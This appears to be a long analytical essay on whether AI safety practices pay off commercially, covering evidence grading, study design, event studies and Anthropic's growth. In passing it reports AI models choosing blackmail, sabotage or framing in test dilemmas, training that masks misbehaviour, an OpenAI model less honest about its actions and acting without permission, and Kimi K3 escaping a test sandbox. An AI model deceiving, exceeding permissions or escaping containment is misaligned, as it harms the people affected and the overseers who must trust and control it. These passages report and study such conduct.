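*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested which kinds of training make a model behave well in situations the training didn't cover. It used invented dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. Its initial training data couldn't have included the blackmail scenario, which Anthropic published later.

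The researchers then gave copies of the model different extra training:

| Extra training material | Unethical choices in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| A set of those examples nearly three times as large | about 1% |
| A far smaller set in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

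The models in the last two rows had similar results, but the one trained to give advice did better in a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic had trained a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

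All the copies started from the same model, so the training material almost certainly explains the differences between them. The amount of material doesn't seem to be the cause, because the results were similar when the researchers repeated part of the comparison with 8,000 examples in every set. However, Anthropic designed both the dilemmas and the broader assessment, and other developers' models may respond differently. A developer could use these results to choose its training material, but it would need sales data to find out whether customers noticed the difference.

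### A safety lead for a team of AI agents

An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out a task, and several agents can work as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams need someone in charge of safety. In one task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the work, or a project manager and eight coders shared it, all running on the same Claude model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

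Each finished program judged 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Its safety score was the share of those 28 that it chose to treat. Teams scored lower than single agents, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, but by only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then changed how the teams worked:

| Arrangement | Safety score compared with an ordinary team |
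|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15 points higher |
| One coder as safety lead | 26 points higher |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 points higher |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points higher |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. So the lead's effect probably came from giving one agent clear authority, not just from mentioning safety.

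Srinivasan and colleagues also tried to explain why teams did worse. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. This explanation is less certain than the effect of the safety lead, because the researchers didn't assign the behaviours. The AI rater also knew how each run had ended, so a halo effect could have biased its ratings, although it had to support them with quotations from the records.

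The results were less clear-cut on a second task, building a program to recommend news articles. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points. Combining a safety lead with a written specification again worked most reliably, but the lead alone helped inconsistently. A firm that uses teams of agents would do better to repeat the experiment on its own tasks than to assume that a 26-point gain will carry over.

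The experiment also produced a "business score", which is easy to mistake for a commercial outcome. In the sepsis task it measured only how little the hospital spent, at $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged. A program that sent everybody home would get a perfect business score and miss all 28 cases. The researchers deliberately set two goals that no program could meet together, treating at least 95% of sepsis patients and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating just 27 patients, all with sepsis, already costs

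(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

Safety and savings conflict here because the researchers designed the task that way. A real hospital would also have to consider lawsuits, its reputation and its licence.

### What Moonshot gave up

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download and run. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the effect by giving the model a short hint and the source code of real software with a known flaw, then allowing it three attempts to take control of the program. The released version succeeded in 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

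Few developers publish a comparison like this, which measures both a loss in capability and a rather modest gain in safety. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. Without the removal, the new model would have improved on that by about 57 points, and the removal reduced that improvement by 9.5 points. Moonshot ran the test itself. Outsiders can test the released model, but they would also need the other version to check the comparison.

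The commercial effect of the removal is unknown. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so the removal turned Moonshot's lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 4.7. Security companies that look for flaws in their clients' software might now prefer DeepSeek, while a cautious bank might prefer Moonshot. Most customers probably never ask a model to break into anything and would care more about whether the removal affected ordinary coding. Moonshot would have to offer both versions to similar customers to estimate the effect on revenue, which would defeat the purpose of removing the material.

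### What research on firms can support

Evidence about firms is weaker than evidence about models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some combining methods. Only two included a controlled experiment.

Interviews are a good way to learn what people do and what gets in their way. The review found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI since 2019 and that more firms had set procedures for it, though many staff still lacked training and support. Most of the evidence for this trend comes from comparing different people in different years, but one study interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too described a growing concern with ethics.

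The count of two experiments may miss studies of profits, because Deng and colleagues included only research that involved practitioners directly. They would have left out a study based solely on company accounts or share prices.

They also found that in regulated fields such as finance and health care, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave staff the expertise or support to carry it out. This is a problem for questionnaires that count safety practices, because an executive at such a firm could truthfully tick "yes" for fairness testing. If the survey then found no link between testing and revenue, the reason might be that few of the firms had actually tested anything.

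Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks*, did use financial data. They searched the text of 2.87 million patents for signs of "human-centric AI", meaning AI that supports people's work and builds in ethical safeguards. They then compared Chinese listed firms, using 16,461 observations from 2015 to 2023. Firms with more human-centric AI had lower idiosyncratic risk, the part of a share price's ups and downs that market-wide movements don't explain.

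Steadier shares aren't necessarily more profitable. A firm that avoids both disasters and gambles will have a steadier share price whether its profits are high or low. Investors who hold shares in hundreds of firms can also largely ignore the ups and downs of any one of them, so they may not pay extra for steadiness.

Patents are also a doubtful measure of a safety practice. A firm can patent an explainable system and never use it, and firms that can afford many patents may have steadier businesses anyway. Liu and colleagues checked their result by matching similar firms and allowing for a time lag, which helps but doesn't rule out an unrecorded confounder. Their data support the abstract's claim that human-centric AI "is associated with" lower risk, but not the introduction's claim that it "significantly reduces" risk.

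Other research on responsible AI doesn't measure firms' results. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, propose a way for firms to manage the tension between value and risk, and 12 experts rated its practical utility 5.4 out of 7 on average. These ratings don't show whether any firm earned more by following the proposal.

### Introduce a practice in random order

A company that uses AI can get much better evidence from its own business. Suppose a bank with 24 business units wants an independent team to test every chatbot, but it can't train enough testers to start everywhere at once. It draws lots to choose six units to start in January, six in April, six in July and six in October. Every unit eventually gets the testing, which makes the lottery easier for managers to accept.

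The bank should compare units that have started with units that are still waiting, in the same months. Say that customers' justified complaints fall from 20 to 14 per 10,000 chats in the units with testing, and from 20 to 16 in the others because the underlying AI model has improved. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the testing with a fall of 6. The right figure is 2:

(20 − 14) − (20 − 16) = 2

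Three problems can distort the comparison. A manager may start testing early, so the bank should analyse each unit by the start date it drew, as researchers did with the inspection lotteries. Testers may find a fault in a model that all 24 units share, and repairing it would also help the units still waiting, making testing look less useful than it is. If testing improves the whole bank's reputation, every unit gains customers at once and the comparison won't show the gain.

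The number of units also matters more than the number of chats, because chats within a unit resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this with a formula:

effective sample = total chats / (1 + (chats per unit − 1) × similarity within units)

With 1,000 chats in each of the 24 units and a similarity of 0.02, the 24,000 chats give only about as much information as 1,140 independent ones. Doubling the chats per unit raises this to about 1,170, while doubling the number of units raises it to about 2,290. A bank with four large divisions would therefore learn little from this design, however many customers it has.

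### Ask buyers to choose

A developer can study its customers with a choice experiment, even though it usually can't split itself into units to compare. Buyers choose between pairs of imaginary AI models that differ in price, accuracy, speed and safety record. The researcher varies these features at random, so the choices show how much each feature matters to buyers.

Suppose the choices fit this formula, with the fee in thousands of dollars a year:

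appeal = 0.6 × (1 if an outsider has audited the model, otherwise 0) − 0.05 × fee

At equal prices, about 65% of buyers would choose the audited model over an otherwise identical one (1 / (1 + e^−0.6) ≈ 0.65). Buyers value the audit as much as a price cut of $12,000 a year (0.6 / 0.05 = 12, in thousands of dollars). A developer with 200 customers would gain $2.4 million a year if all of them paid that much more. An audit programme that cost $4 million would lose money unless it also won new customers or prevented losses.

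Buyers tend to overstate in surveys what they would pay for safety, because the money is hypothetical and few people like to look careless. The person who fills in the survey also may not be the one who signs the contract. A developer can reduce both problems by making real offers, for example by showing randomly chosen customers an optional audited version at different prices and counting how many buy it.

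Buyers in a choice experiment also learn which model is safer, which they may not know in a real market. The result helps a developer decide whether to pay for an audit, but it overstates what the developer would earn from safety work that customers can't see.

For another estimate, a broker could ask several insurers to quote for the same company with and without independent testing. If the company has a 2% chance of an incident each year and an incident costs $500,000 on average, its expected loss is $10,000 a year, so testing that halves the chance would justify a discount of about $5,000. If insurers offered no discount, that would be only weak evidence that testing doesn't work, because they still struggle to tell safer AI systems from riskier ones.

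### Measure how share prices react

An event study estimates how much investors think a piece of news is worth. The researcher works out how a company's shares would normally have moved that day, given what the market did, and subtracts this from the actual change:

abnormal return = company's return − (sensitivity to the market × market's return)

Suppose a company's chatbot leaks customer data and its shares fall by 3% on a day when the market falls by 1%. If the shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, the abnormal return is −3% − (1.2 × −1%) = −1.8%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is an abnormal loss of $180 million.

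But the $180 million is the cost of a leak, and the return on a safety practice also depends on how much it lowers the chance of one. If a practice lowers that chance from 2% to 1% a year, it saves on average 1% of $180 million, or $1.8 million a year. That might justify a team of testers, but not a long delay to an important product.

A single event is also hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2 points from day to day, a fall of 1.8 points is unremarkable. An average over 25 unrelated incidents has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, small enough to detect a fall of that size. The sample should include incidents that didn't make headlines, since newspapers may have covered the others partly because the shares fell.

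Good news is harder to study because companies choose when to announce it and what to announce with it. Liu and colleagues mention that IBM's shares rose sharply after it announced a partnership with Anthropic that featured governance and human oversight, and suggest that investors reward this approach. But investors may have expected new sales from the deal, and might have been just as pleased without the governance.

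### Why OpenAI's cancelled release is a poor lottery

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission. But it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone.

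A researcher can't learn what OpenAI would have earned from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra by comparing its growth over the following months with that of a rival that released its model on time. This isn't a natural experiment, because OpenAI cancelled the release in response to its test results rather than at random. If OpenAI had released the model, some customers might have left after an agent did something they hadn't authorised. The rival's model may not have had that fault.

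Customers also learned from the announcement that OpenAI was willing to cancel a launch, that its latest model had been deceptive in tests, and that they wouldn't get a more capable product in October. The first might attract them and the other two might put them off, but sales figures would show only the combined effect.

Other events around that time would further confuse the comparison, because any of them could have changed OpenAI's business that autumn. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. The day after the announcement, OpenAI was due to hold its annual conference for software developers, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

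A better test would need a delay unrelated to the model. For example, if a government laboratory tested new models in random order, some developers would wait a month longer than others by chance. Comparing them would show the effect of a month's delay, but not the value of the testing itself. Even then, a few dozen releases might be too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

### How many firms it takes to count incidents

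Measuring whether a practice prevents harm at firms sounds simpler than measuring profit, because a researcher only has to count incidents. But rare events require very large samples. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of firm-years needed in each group (one firm observed for one year is one firm-year) is approximately

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

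Here p₁ is the yearly chance of an incident without the practice, and p₂ is the chance with it. The 7.85 comes from the chosen levels of significance and power: (1.96 + 0.84)², before rounding. For a fall from 2% to 1%, this gives

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The researcher would expect about 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other. Other rates give very different answers:

| Chance of an incident without the practice | Chance with it | Firm-years needed in each group |
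|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 8% | 4% | about 550 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | about 10,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 |

If PwC's assumed rate of 2% is ten times too high, a study planned around it would have about a tenth of the firms it needs, and would probably detect no effect even if the practice halved the risk.

Following firms for longer helps less than it seems to. A study of 460 firms over five years has 2,300 firm-years, but a careless firm tends to stay careless, so its five years provide less information than one year from each of five firms. The AI systems will also change greatly over the five years. There are too few AI developers for this approach to work. Even 20 developers followed for ten years would provide only 200 firm-years, and a practice that works on today's models may be useless on their successors.

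### When near misses and test scores mislead

Because incidents are rare, researchers often count more common events, such as near misses or test failures, which statisticians call surrogate outcomes. A researcher who switches from incidents, which affect 2% of firms a year, to near misses, which affect 20%, needs less than a tenth as many firms. But the smaller study is useful only if fewer near misses mean fewer incidents.

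The number of near misses a firm records depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose a firm has ten near misses a year and notices 30% of them, so it records three. It then introduces monitoring, which halves the true number to five and catches 80% of those. The firm now records four, so its safety appears to have worsened by a third even though it has half as many near misses.

The same thing happens when outsiders test a model. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how Moonshot's earlier model got out of a secure test environment in Britain and reached the internet through a configuration flaw. The escape harmed nobody directly, but it now appears in the OECD's incident monitor. A similar model that nobody had tested this way would have no such entry. Ranking developers by these entries would therefore penalise those whose models receive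 the most scrutiny.

Near misses and serious accidents can also have different causes. A filter for rude answers may prevent most of a chatbot's recorded failures without preventing leaks of customer data. Researchers should therefore count near misses of the same kind as the harm they care about, even if those are rarer.

Test scores mislead when the developer has trained the model to pass the test, as Kutasov and colleagues found with their dilemmas. A company choosing between two models can't tell from their published scores which developer did this. The company can ask each developer whether it trained the model on cases like those in the test, and write a few dozen test cases of its own and keep them secret.

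A firm can check whether a test score is a good substitute for real outcomes by comparing it with what happens later. A bank could score 200 chatbots before release, then see whether those with the worst scores caused the most refunds and complaints. This comparison would require releasing some chatbots with mediocre scores, so the bank should start with chatbots that answer questions about opening hours rather than ones that can move money.

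## Set the standard of evidence to the decision

A government deciding whether to leave AI safety to the market needs far better evidence that safety pays than a bank deciding whether to try out a testing team in one division. The bank can disband the team a few months later if nothing improves, but the government may discover its mistake only after people have come to harm. Because they need different standards of evidence, asking whether the claim is "proven" doesn't help either of them much.

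The six-level scale below matches the strength of the evidence to the decision. It is a proposal that no official body has adopted, and it borrows from three schemes that reviewers use in labour policy, medicine and management.

### How reviewers grade evidence in other fields

CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's review service, rates how confident a reader can be that a practice, and not something else, caused a result. Its *Causal Evidence Guidelines, Version 2.2* (2022) contain three ratings. Reviewers give "high" almost only to well-run randomised trials. A matched comparison can get "moderate" at best. A survey that finds a correlation and presents it as cause and effect gets "low". A high rating doesn't mean the practice worked, since a careful trial can show that it did nothing.

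For a moderate rating, the two groups must have been similar before the practice began. If a study compares firms at a single time, controlling for basic facts such as size is usually not enough, and reviewers look for controls for earlier values of the outcome. Waddock and Graves didn't adjust for companies' earlier profits, so their finding that good conduct leads to profit would probably get a low rating. CLEAR also warns against comparisons in which only one unit used the practice. If a single developer adopts a practice and outgrows its rivals, its growth may be due to the practice or to anything else peculiar to that developer.

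CLEAR sets numerical limits on dropouts in randomised trials. Suppose a lottery assigns testing to 100 of 200 banks, and two years later 30 of those banks and 10 of the others have left the study. When 20% of the sample has left, CLEAR allows the two groups' dropout rates to differ by 5.4 percentage points under its stricter limit and 10 under its more lenient one. Here they differ by 20, so the trial can no longer get a high rating.

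Medical reviewers rate evidence with a scheme called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four grades from high to very low. Randomised trials start at high and other studies at low (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 4*). Reviewers can then lower the grade for any of the five reasons listed in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*: bias, imprecision, inconsistent results, indirect evidence and publication bias. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if a bigger dose has a bigger effect, or if the remaining confounders would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

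Several of these rules carry over to claims about AI safety. A report on treated patients alone is almost always rated very low, because it has no comparison group. The exception is harm that only the treatment could cause. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy reliably measured the rate of perforated bowels (0.85 per 1,000) without a comparison group, because people who don't have the procedure almost never suffer one. Similarly, a developer can count how many launches its testing team delayed, but it can't tell from that count whether the team raised sales.

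The rule about large effects is easy to misuse. Reviewers consider raising the grade one level if an outcome is more than twice as common in one group as in the other, and two levels if it is more than five times as common, because few confounders could produce such a gap. EY's ratio of 1.34 is too small to qualify. Grant Thornton's ratio of 3.9 and SAS's of over 15 are large enough, but the rule applies only to studies without other serious sources of bias, which excludes self-reported surveys like these.

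A dose-response pattern can mislead too. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but smoking explained the pattern, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee. If firms with eight safety practices grow faster than firms with four, the reason could be that firms with more money adopt more practices and also grow faster.

Publication bias is probably the most relevant of GRADE's concerns, because consultancies pay for their own research and decide what to publish. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 trials of antidepressants that companies had registered with the American drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen good results in 48 out of 51, or 94%,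 when the true share across all 74 was 51%. The regulator's register made it possible to find the missing trials, but consultancies don't have to register their surveys.

The Center for Evidence-Based Management applies similar ideas to business research. Its *Guideline for Critically Appraised Topics in Management and Organizations* (2017) ranks studies of cause and effect on six levels from AA to E, with one-off surveys at D and case studies at E. To support a causal claim, a study has to show that the practice and the outcome vary together and that the practice came first, and it has to rule out other plausible explanations.

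The ranking depends on the question. CEBMa's *Overview Methodological Appropriateness* (2025) gives a one-off survey a trustworthiness of 60% for questions about effects but 90% for questions about how common something is. EY's survey may therefore be good evidence of how many large companies monitor their AI, even though it is poor evidence that monitoring raises revenue. The overview doesn't explain where the percentages come from, so it is safer to treat them as a ranking than as the chance that a finding is true.

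### A six-level scale for claims that safety pays

Nearly every published claim that AI safety pays off would get CLEAR's "low" rating, whether it rests on a simulation or a survey of 1,000 executives. The proposed scale divides that rating into finer levels.

| Level | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assertion or simulation | Nobody has observed the effect |
| 2 | Selected cases | The author may have picked the successes |
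| 3 | Self-reported survey | Optimism, the halo effect, confounders or reverse causation could explain the result |
| 4 | Independent measures of a full population of firms, with dates of adoption | Firms that chose the practice may differ in ways nobody recorded |
| 5 | Natural experiment, with similar trends in both groups beforehand | The result may be a fluke, or one of many that the researchers could have reported |
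| 6 | Pre-registered randomised or staggered test that another team has repeated | The result may not hold for other firms or later AI models |

A full population means every firm on the original list, including those that later failed. Pre-registration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the results. The top level requires pre-registration because of the danger of multiple comparisons. CLEAR's reviewers mention this danger in their notes on a study but don't lower its rating for it. The top level also requires a repeat, in line with a sample report in CEBMa's guideline that calls any single study "merely indicative". A single randomised test therefore counts as Level 5 until another team confirms it.

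A study starts at the level of its design and drops one level if it measured something other than the practice or outcome in the claim. For example, PwC's *Want ROI from AI?* reports that the most "AI-fit" companies get 7.2 times as much revenue and efficiency from AI as other businesses. Governance and risk together are only one of the six foundations that PwC credits, so the figure is weak evidence about governance itself. A study also drops a level if outsiders can't check it.

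Safety outcomes and commercial outcomes need separate grades, even when they come from the same study. GRADE's reviewers have a similar rule, because knowing which patients received a drug may affect how doctors rate pain but not whether they record a death. In a study of AI monitoring, a count of refunds from the accounts could be reliable even if executives' estimates of extra sales were not.

### What every claim should disclose

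A reader can't assign a level without some basic facts. Anyone who publishes a claim that safety pays should disclose at least the following:

- The sampling frame, and how the researchers chose firms from it.
- How many firms dropped out, separately for those with the practice and those without it.
- The date on which each firm began to use the practice.
- Who or what supplied each measure, such as an executive's answer, a system log or audited accounts.
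- How many analyses the researchers ran, including those they didn't report.
- Who paid for the research, and whether they sell anything that the result would promote.
- The names of the firms or, if they must stay confidential, the name of an independent party that checked the records.

Most of this would fit on one page, and the researchers should already have it. Readers may need the number of analyses most, but it is the item whose absence they are least likely to notice. Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025) lists five benefits from EY's survey, including innovation and employee satisfaction. With EY's ten responsible AI measures, that makes 50 possible pairings of a measure with a benefit.

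If an item is missing, the reader can ask the researcher for it. If no answer comes, it is reasonable to assume the less favourable possibility. For example, if a study gives no dates, the reader can assume that growth came before the practice. This will sometimes be unfair to a researcher who left out a detail to save space, but the researcher can correct the mistake with a short reply.

### Grades for the main claims

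The grades below apply the scale to the consultancies' claims and the workplace studies. A dash means the study didn't address that kind of outcome.

| Claim or study | Safety outcome | Commercial outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY: monitoring and revenue growth | – | 3 | The same executives reported both |
| EY: controls and losses from AI | 2 | 3 | Counts the firm's losses, not harm to others |
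| Grant Thornton: governance and revenue growth | – | 2 | Compares stages of AI use, not governance |
| PwC: up to 4% higher valuation | 1 | 1 | Simulated companies |
| PwC: the airline and the financial firm | – | 1 | Selected cases that outsiders can't check |
| PwC: 58% of executives see a better return | – | 2 | Opinions, not results |
| California inspections | 5 | 5 for jobs and payroll; none for profit | Lottery, with similar trends beforehand |
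| Federal inspections | 5 | Not gradable | Lottery, but no ranges for business results |
| Oregon organisations | – | 3 | Official records of injuries, not of safety practices |

PwC's 58% drops a level because the executives may have been judging potential returns. On its survey page, PwC writes that nearly 60% of executives say responsible AI "boosts" return on investment. But in PwC's *Driving value through Responsible AI*, Jennifer Kosar, who leads the firm's AI assurance work in the United States, says 58% think it "can enhance" the return. An executive could agree with the second statement without having seen any return.

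The Oregon grade is the most debatable. Official records are much better evidence than executives' impressions, so another reader might reasonably leave it at Level 4. It drops to Level 3 here because a clean injury record can be due to luck.

The federal study has no grade for business results because the planned results are missing from the journal article. GRADE reviewers treat a missing planned outcome as a warning sign, although the researchers may have run out of space.

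No claim about AI gets more than a 3 for its commercial outcome. The inspection studies score higher, but their grades apply to factories and other hazardous workplaces. They would drop at least one level as evidence about AI firms, because that evidence is indirect.

### How much evidence each decision needs

The confidence that a decision requires depends on what the decision-maker would gain if the claim were true and lose if it were false. Acting on the claim is worthwhile on average if the chance that it is true is greater than

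required confidence = loss if false / (loss if false + gain if true)

Suppose that a bank can try out independent testing in one division for $20,000, and that it would come out $180,000 ahead if testing pays. It needs only 20 / (20 + 180), or 10% confidence. The other figures in this table are also invented:

| Decision | Loss if the claim is false | Net gain if it is true | Required confidence | Suggested minimum |
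|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company runs a small pilot that it can reverse | $20,000 | $180,000 | 10% | Level 2 |
| A company spends heavily on a full programme | $10 million | $5 million | 67% | Level 4, or a successful pilot of its own |
| An investor pays extra for a developer because it is safe | $400 million | $100 million | 80% | Level 5 |
| A regulator relies on the market to supply safety | $500 million in harm | $50 million in saved compliance costs | 91% | Level 6 |

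The levels don't translate directly into percentages. A Level 6 study that found no benefit should reduce confidence in the claim, and a brochure of hand-picked successes should barely change that confidence, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. But a reader who wants to be 80% or 90% sure will almost always need evidence from the upper half of the scale.

For the pilot, even an unnamed case may be enough if it describes a problem the company recognises in itself, because the company risks little. If it chooses by lottery which teams start first, the pilot will also produce better evidence than anything the company could have read. Marenco, who appraises research for a living, similarly advises acting on strong evidence, considering suggestive evidence, and gathering more where the evidence is weak.

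A large programme is harder to reverse than a small one because the company will have hired staff and signed contracts. The company's board should ask for dated figures from the accounts and logs of firms of a similar size. If nobody has published them, the company can expand the programme in stages and check the results after each one.

An investor who pays $400 million extra for a developer is betting that safety will raise that firm's profits. There are so few developers that Level 5 evidence may not exist for years. Until then, the investor can still buy the shares because of the developer's products and customers, but shouldn't add a premium for safety based on surveys of enterprise adopters.

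The regulator needs the strongest evidence because other people will be harmed if it is wrong. It needs to know both that the practice reduces harm and that it is profitable enough for most firms to adopt it without being told to. A practice that pays at only half of all firms leaves the customers of the other half unprotected. Regulators can check adoption directly by counting the firms that use the practice. If few do, either it doesn't pay or firms don't know that it does, and in both cases the market isn't supplying it.

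### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

High standards of proof have been misused in public policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped with such a campaign and later regretted it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

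One of their targets is a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. The argument has some merit, because a ban on a type of AI model could cost a great deal and prevent nothing if the danger turned out to be imaginary, and an expensive law is hard to repeal.

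Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so waiting for more of it favours inaction. Companies choose what to disclose about their failures, and researchers study harms that are easy to measure more than harms that are not. The data may also show no sign of the worst accidents before they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before exploding on its tenth launch.

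They also point out that five of the 17 authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, which the article didn't disclose. It later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't say what they were. The omission is a good reason to put funding on a list of minimum disclosures, but it doesn't refute the article's argument, which a reader can judge without knowing who wrote it.

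To get out of the deadlock, Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban, but is a reason to introduce reporting requirements at once, because the reports will provide some of the missing evidence.

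This is convincing for registration and incident reports, which mostly involve paperwork, but less so for independent risk assessments, which require money and staff time. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do most of this work. Smaller developers may not have, but a rule can exempt them by applying only above a certain level of spending or computing power.

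The two sides have also moved closer. By mid-2025, Bommasani and several of his co-authors were recommending that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. They still want strong evidence before governments impose costly rules, but they no longer expect that evidence to appear without government help.

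Process rules would also supply much of the evidence missing from research on whether safety pays. A public record of when each developer began independent testing, and of its serious incidents since, would give researchers the dates and independent measures that Level 4 requires. Companies are unlikely to publish such records voluntarily. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies about engineers who report a possible design flaw by email, because an opposing lawyer could use the email in court.

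The proposed scale would delay action if people applied it only to one side. A government that declines to regulate because "safety pays anyway" is also relying on a claim, and the best commercial evidence for it in AI is currently a Level 3 survey. If critics of a safety rule demand strong proof that the rule is necessary, its supporters can fairly demand equally strong proof that the market will achieve the rule's aim without it.

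### Safety that never earns a profit

Medicine has well-developed guidance on when to act on weak evidence. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt (2025) advises experts to recommend a treatment strongly only when the evidence is of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for people who write medical guidelines, lists five such circumstances. They include life-threatening situations and treatments that might do catastrophic harm. In all five, the experts would have little to regret if the recommendation later proved mistaken.

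For example, the World Health Organization strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir for avian influenza, although the evidence came from seasonal influenza. The disease killed many of its victims and no other treatment worked. If the drug had proved useless, patients would have lost little by taking it.

The formula for required confidence gives the same answer for a dangerous AI model. Suppose a one-month delay costs a developer $100 million. If the model is as dangerous as some of its testers fear, the delay also gives defenders time to prevent $5 billion in damage, a net gain of $4.9 billion. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that those testers are right is above 100 / (100 + 4,900), or 2%, so Level 2 evidence could be enough. The developer might still lose money by waiting, because most of the $5 billion in damage would have fallen on other people.

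A safety practice can therefore be worth having even if it never makes the firm any money. Health inspectors require restaurant workers to wash their hands without first asking for evidence that it increases revenue. There is good evidence that the federal safety inspections reduce injuries and almost none about their effect on profit, but the missing evidence on profit is no reason to stop them. It would make sense to stop them if evidence showed that they prevent too little harm to justify their cost to everyone involved.

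Promising a profit to protect a safety budget can backfire, even though boards like such promises. If a board funds a testing team because of a predicted 4% rise in valuation, and the rise doesn't come, the board has a reason to close the team even if the team stopped two dangerous launches that year. A manager who asked for the same money to prevent harm, and reported each year how much harm the team had prevented, would have a much better case for keeping the team.

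## A worked case: Anthropic's growth and its reputation for safety

Anthropic is the best-known example of a developer that promised to put safety first and then succeeded commercially. Its annual revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025, and in November 2026 it held the largest initial public offering on record. Both the promise and the growth are well documented, but it is much harder to show that one caused the other.

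### From a withheld chatbot to a record offering

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and started the company in early 2021. By the summer of 2022 they had trained their first chatbot, Claude, and Dario Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME judged in 2024 that Amodei's decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In the same article Jack Clark, another founder, described the company's bet: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money".

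| Period | Revenue | Multiple of the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 11.9 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.731 billion | – |
| April to June 2026 | $11.555 billion | 2.4 |
| July to September 2026 | $16.956 billion | 1.5 |

The yearly figures come from *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), and the last two rows come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The figure for early 2026 is the first-half total minus the second-quarter figure.

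Some sources give higher figures. *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on the company's founding ideas, puts 2024 revenue at $1 billion, probably by extending the rate of sales at the end of the year over twelve months. If a company grows tenfold in a year, revenue annualised this way can be more than double what customers paid that year.

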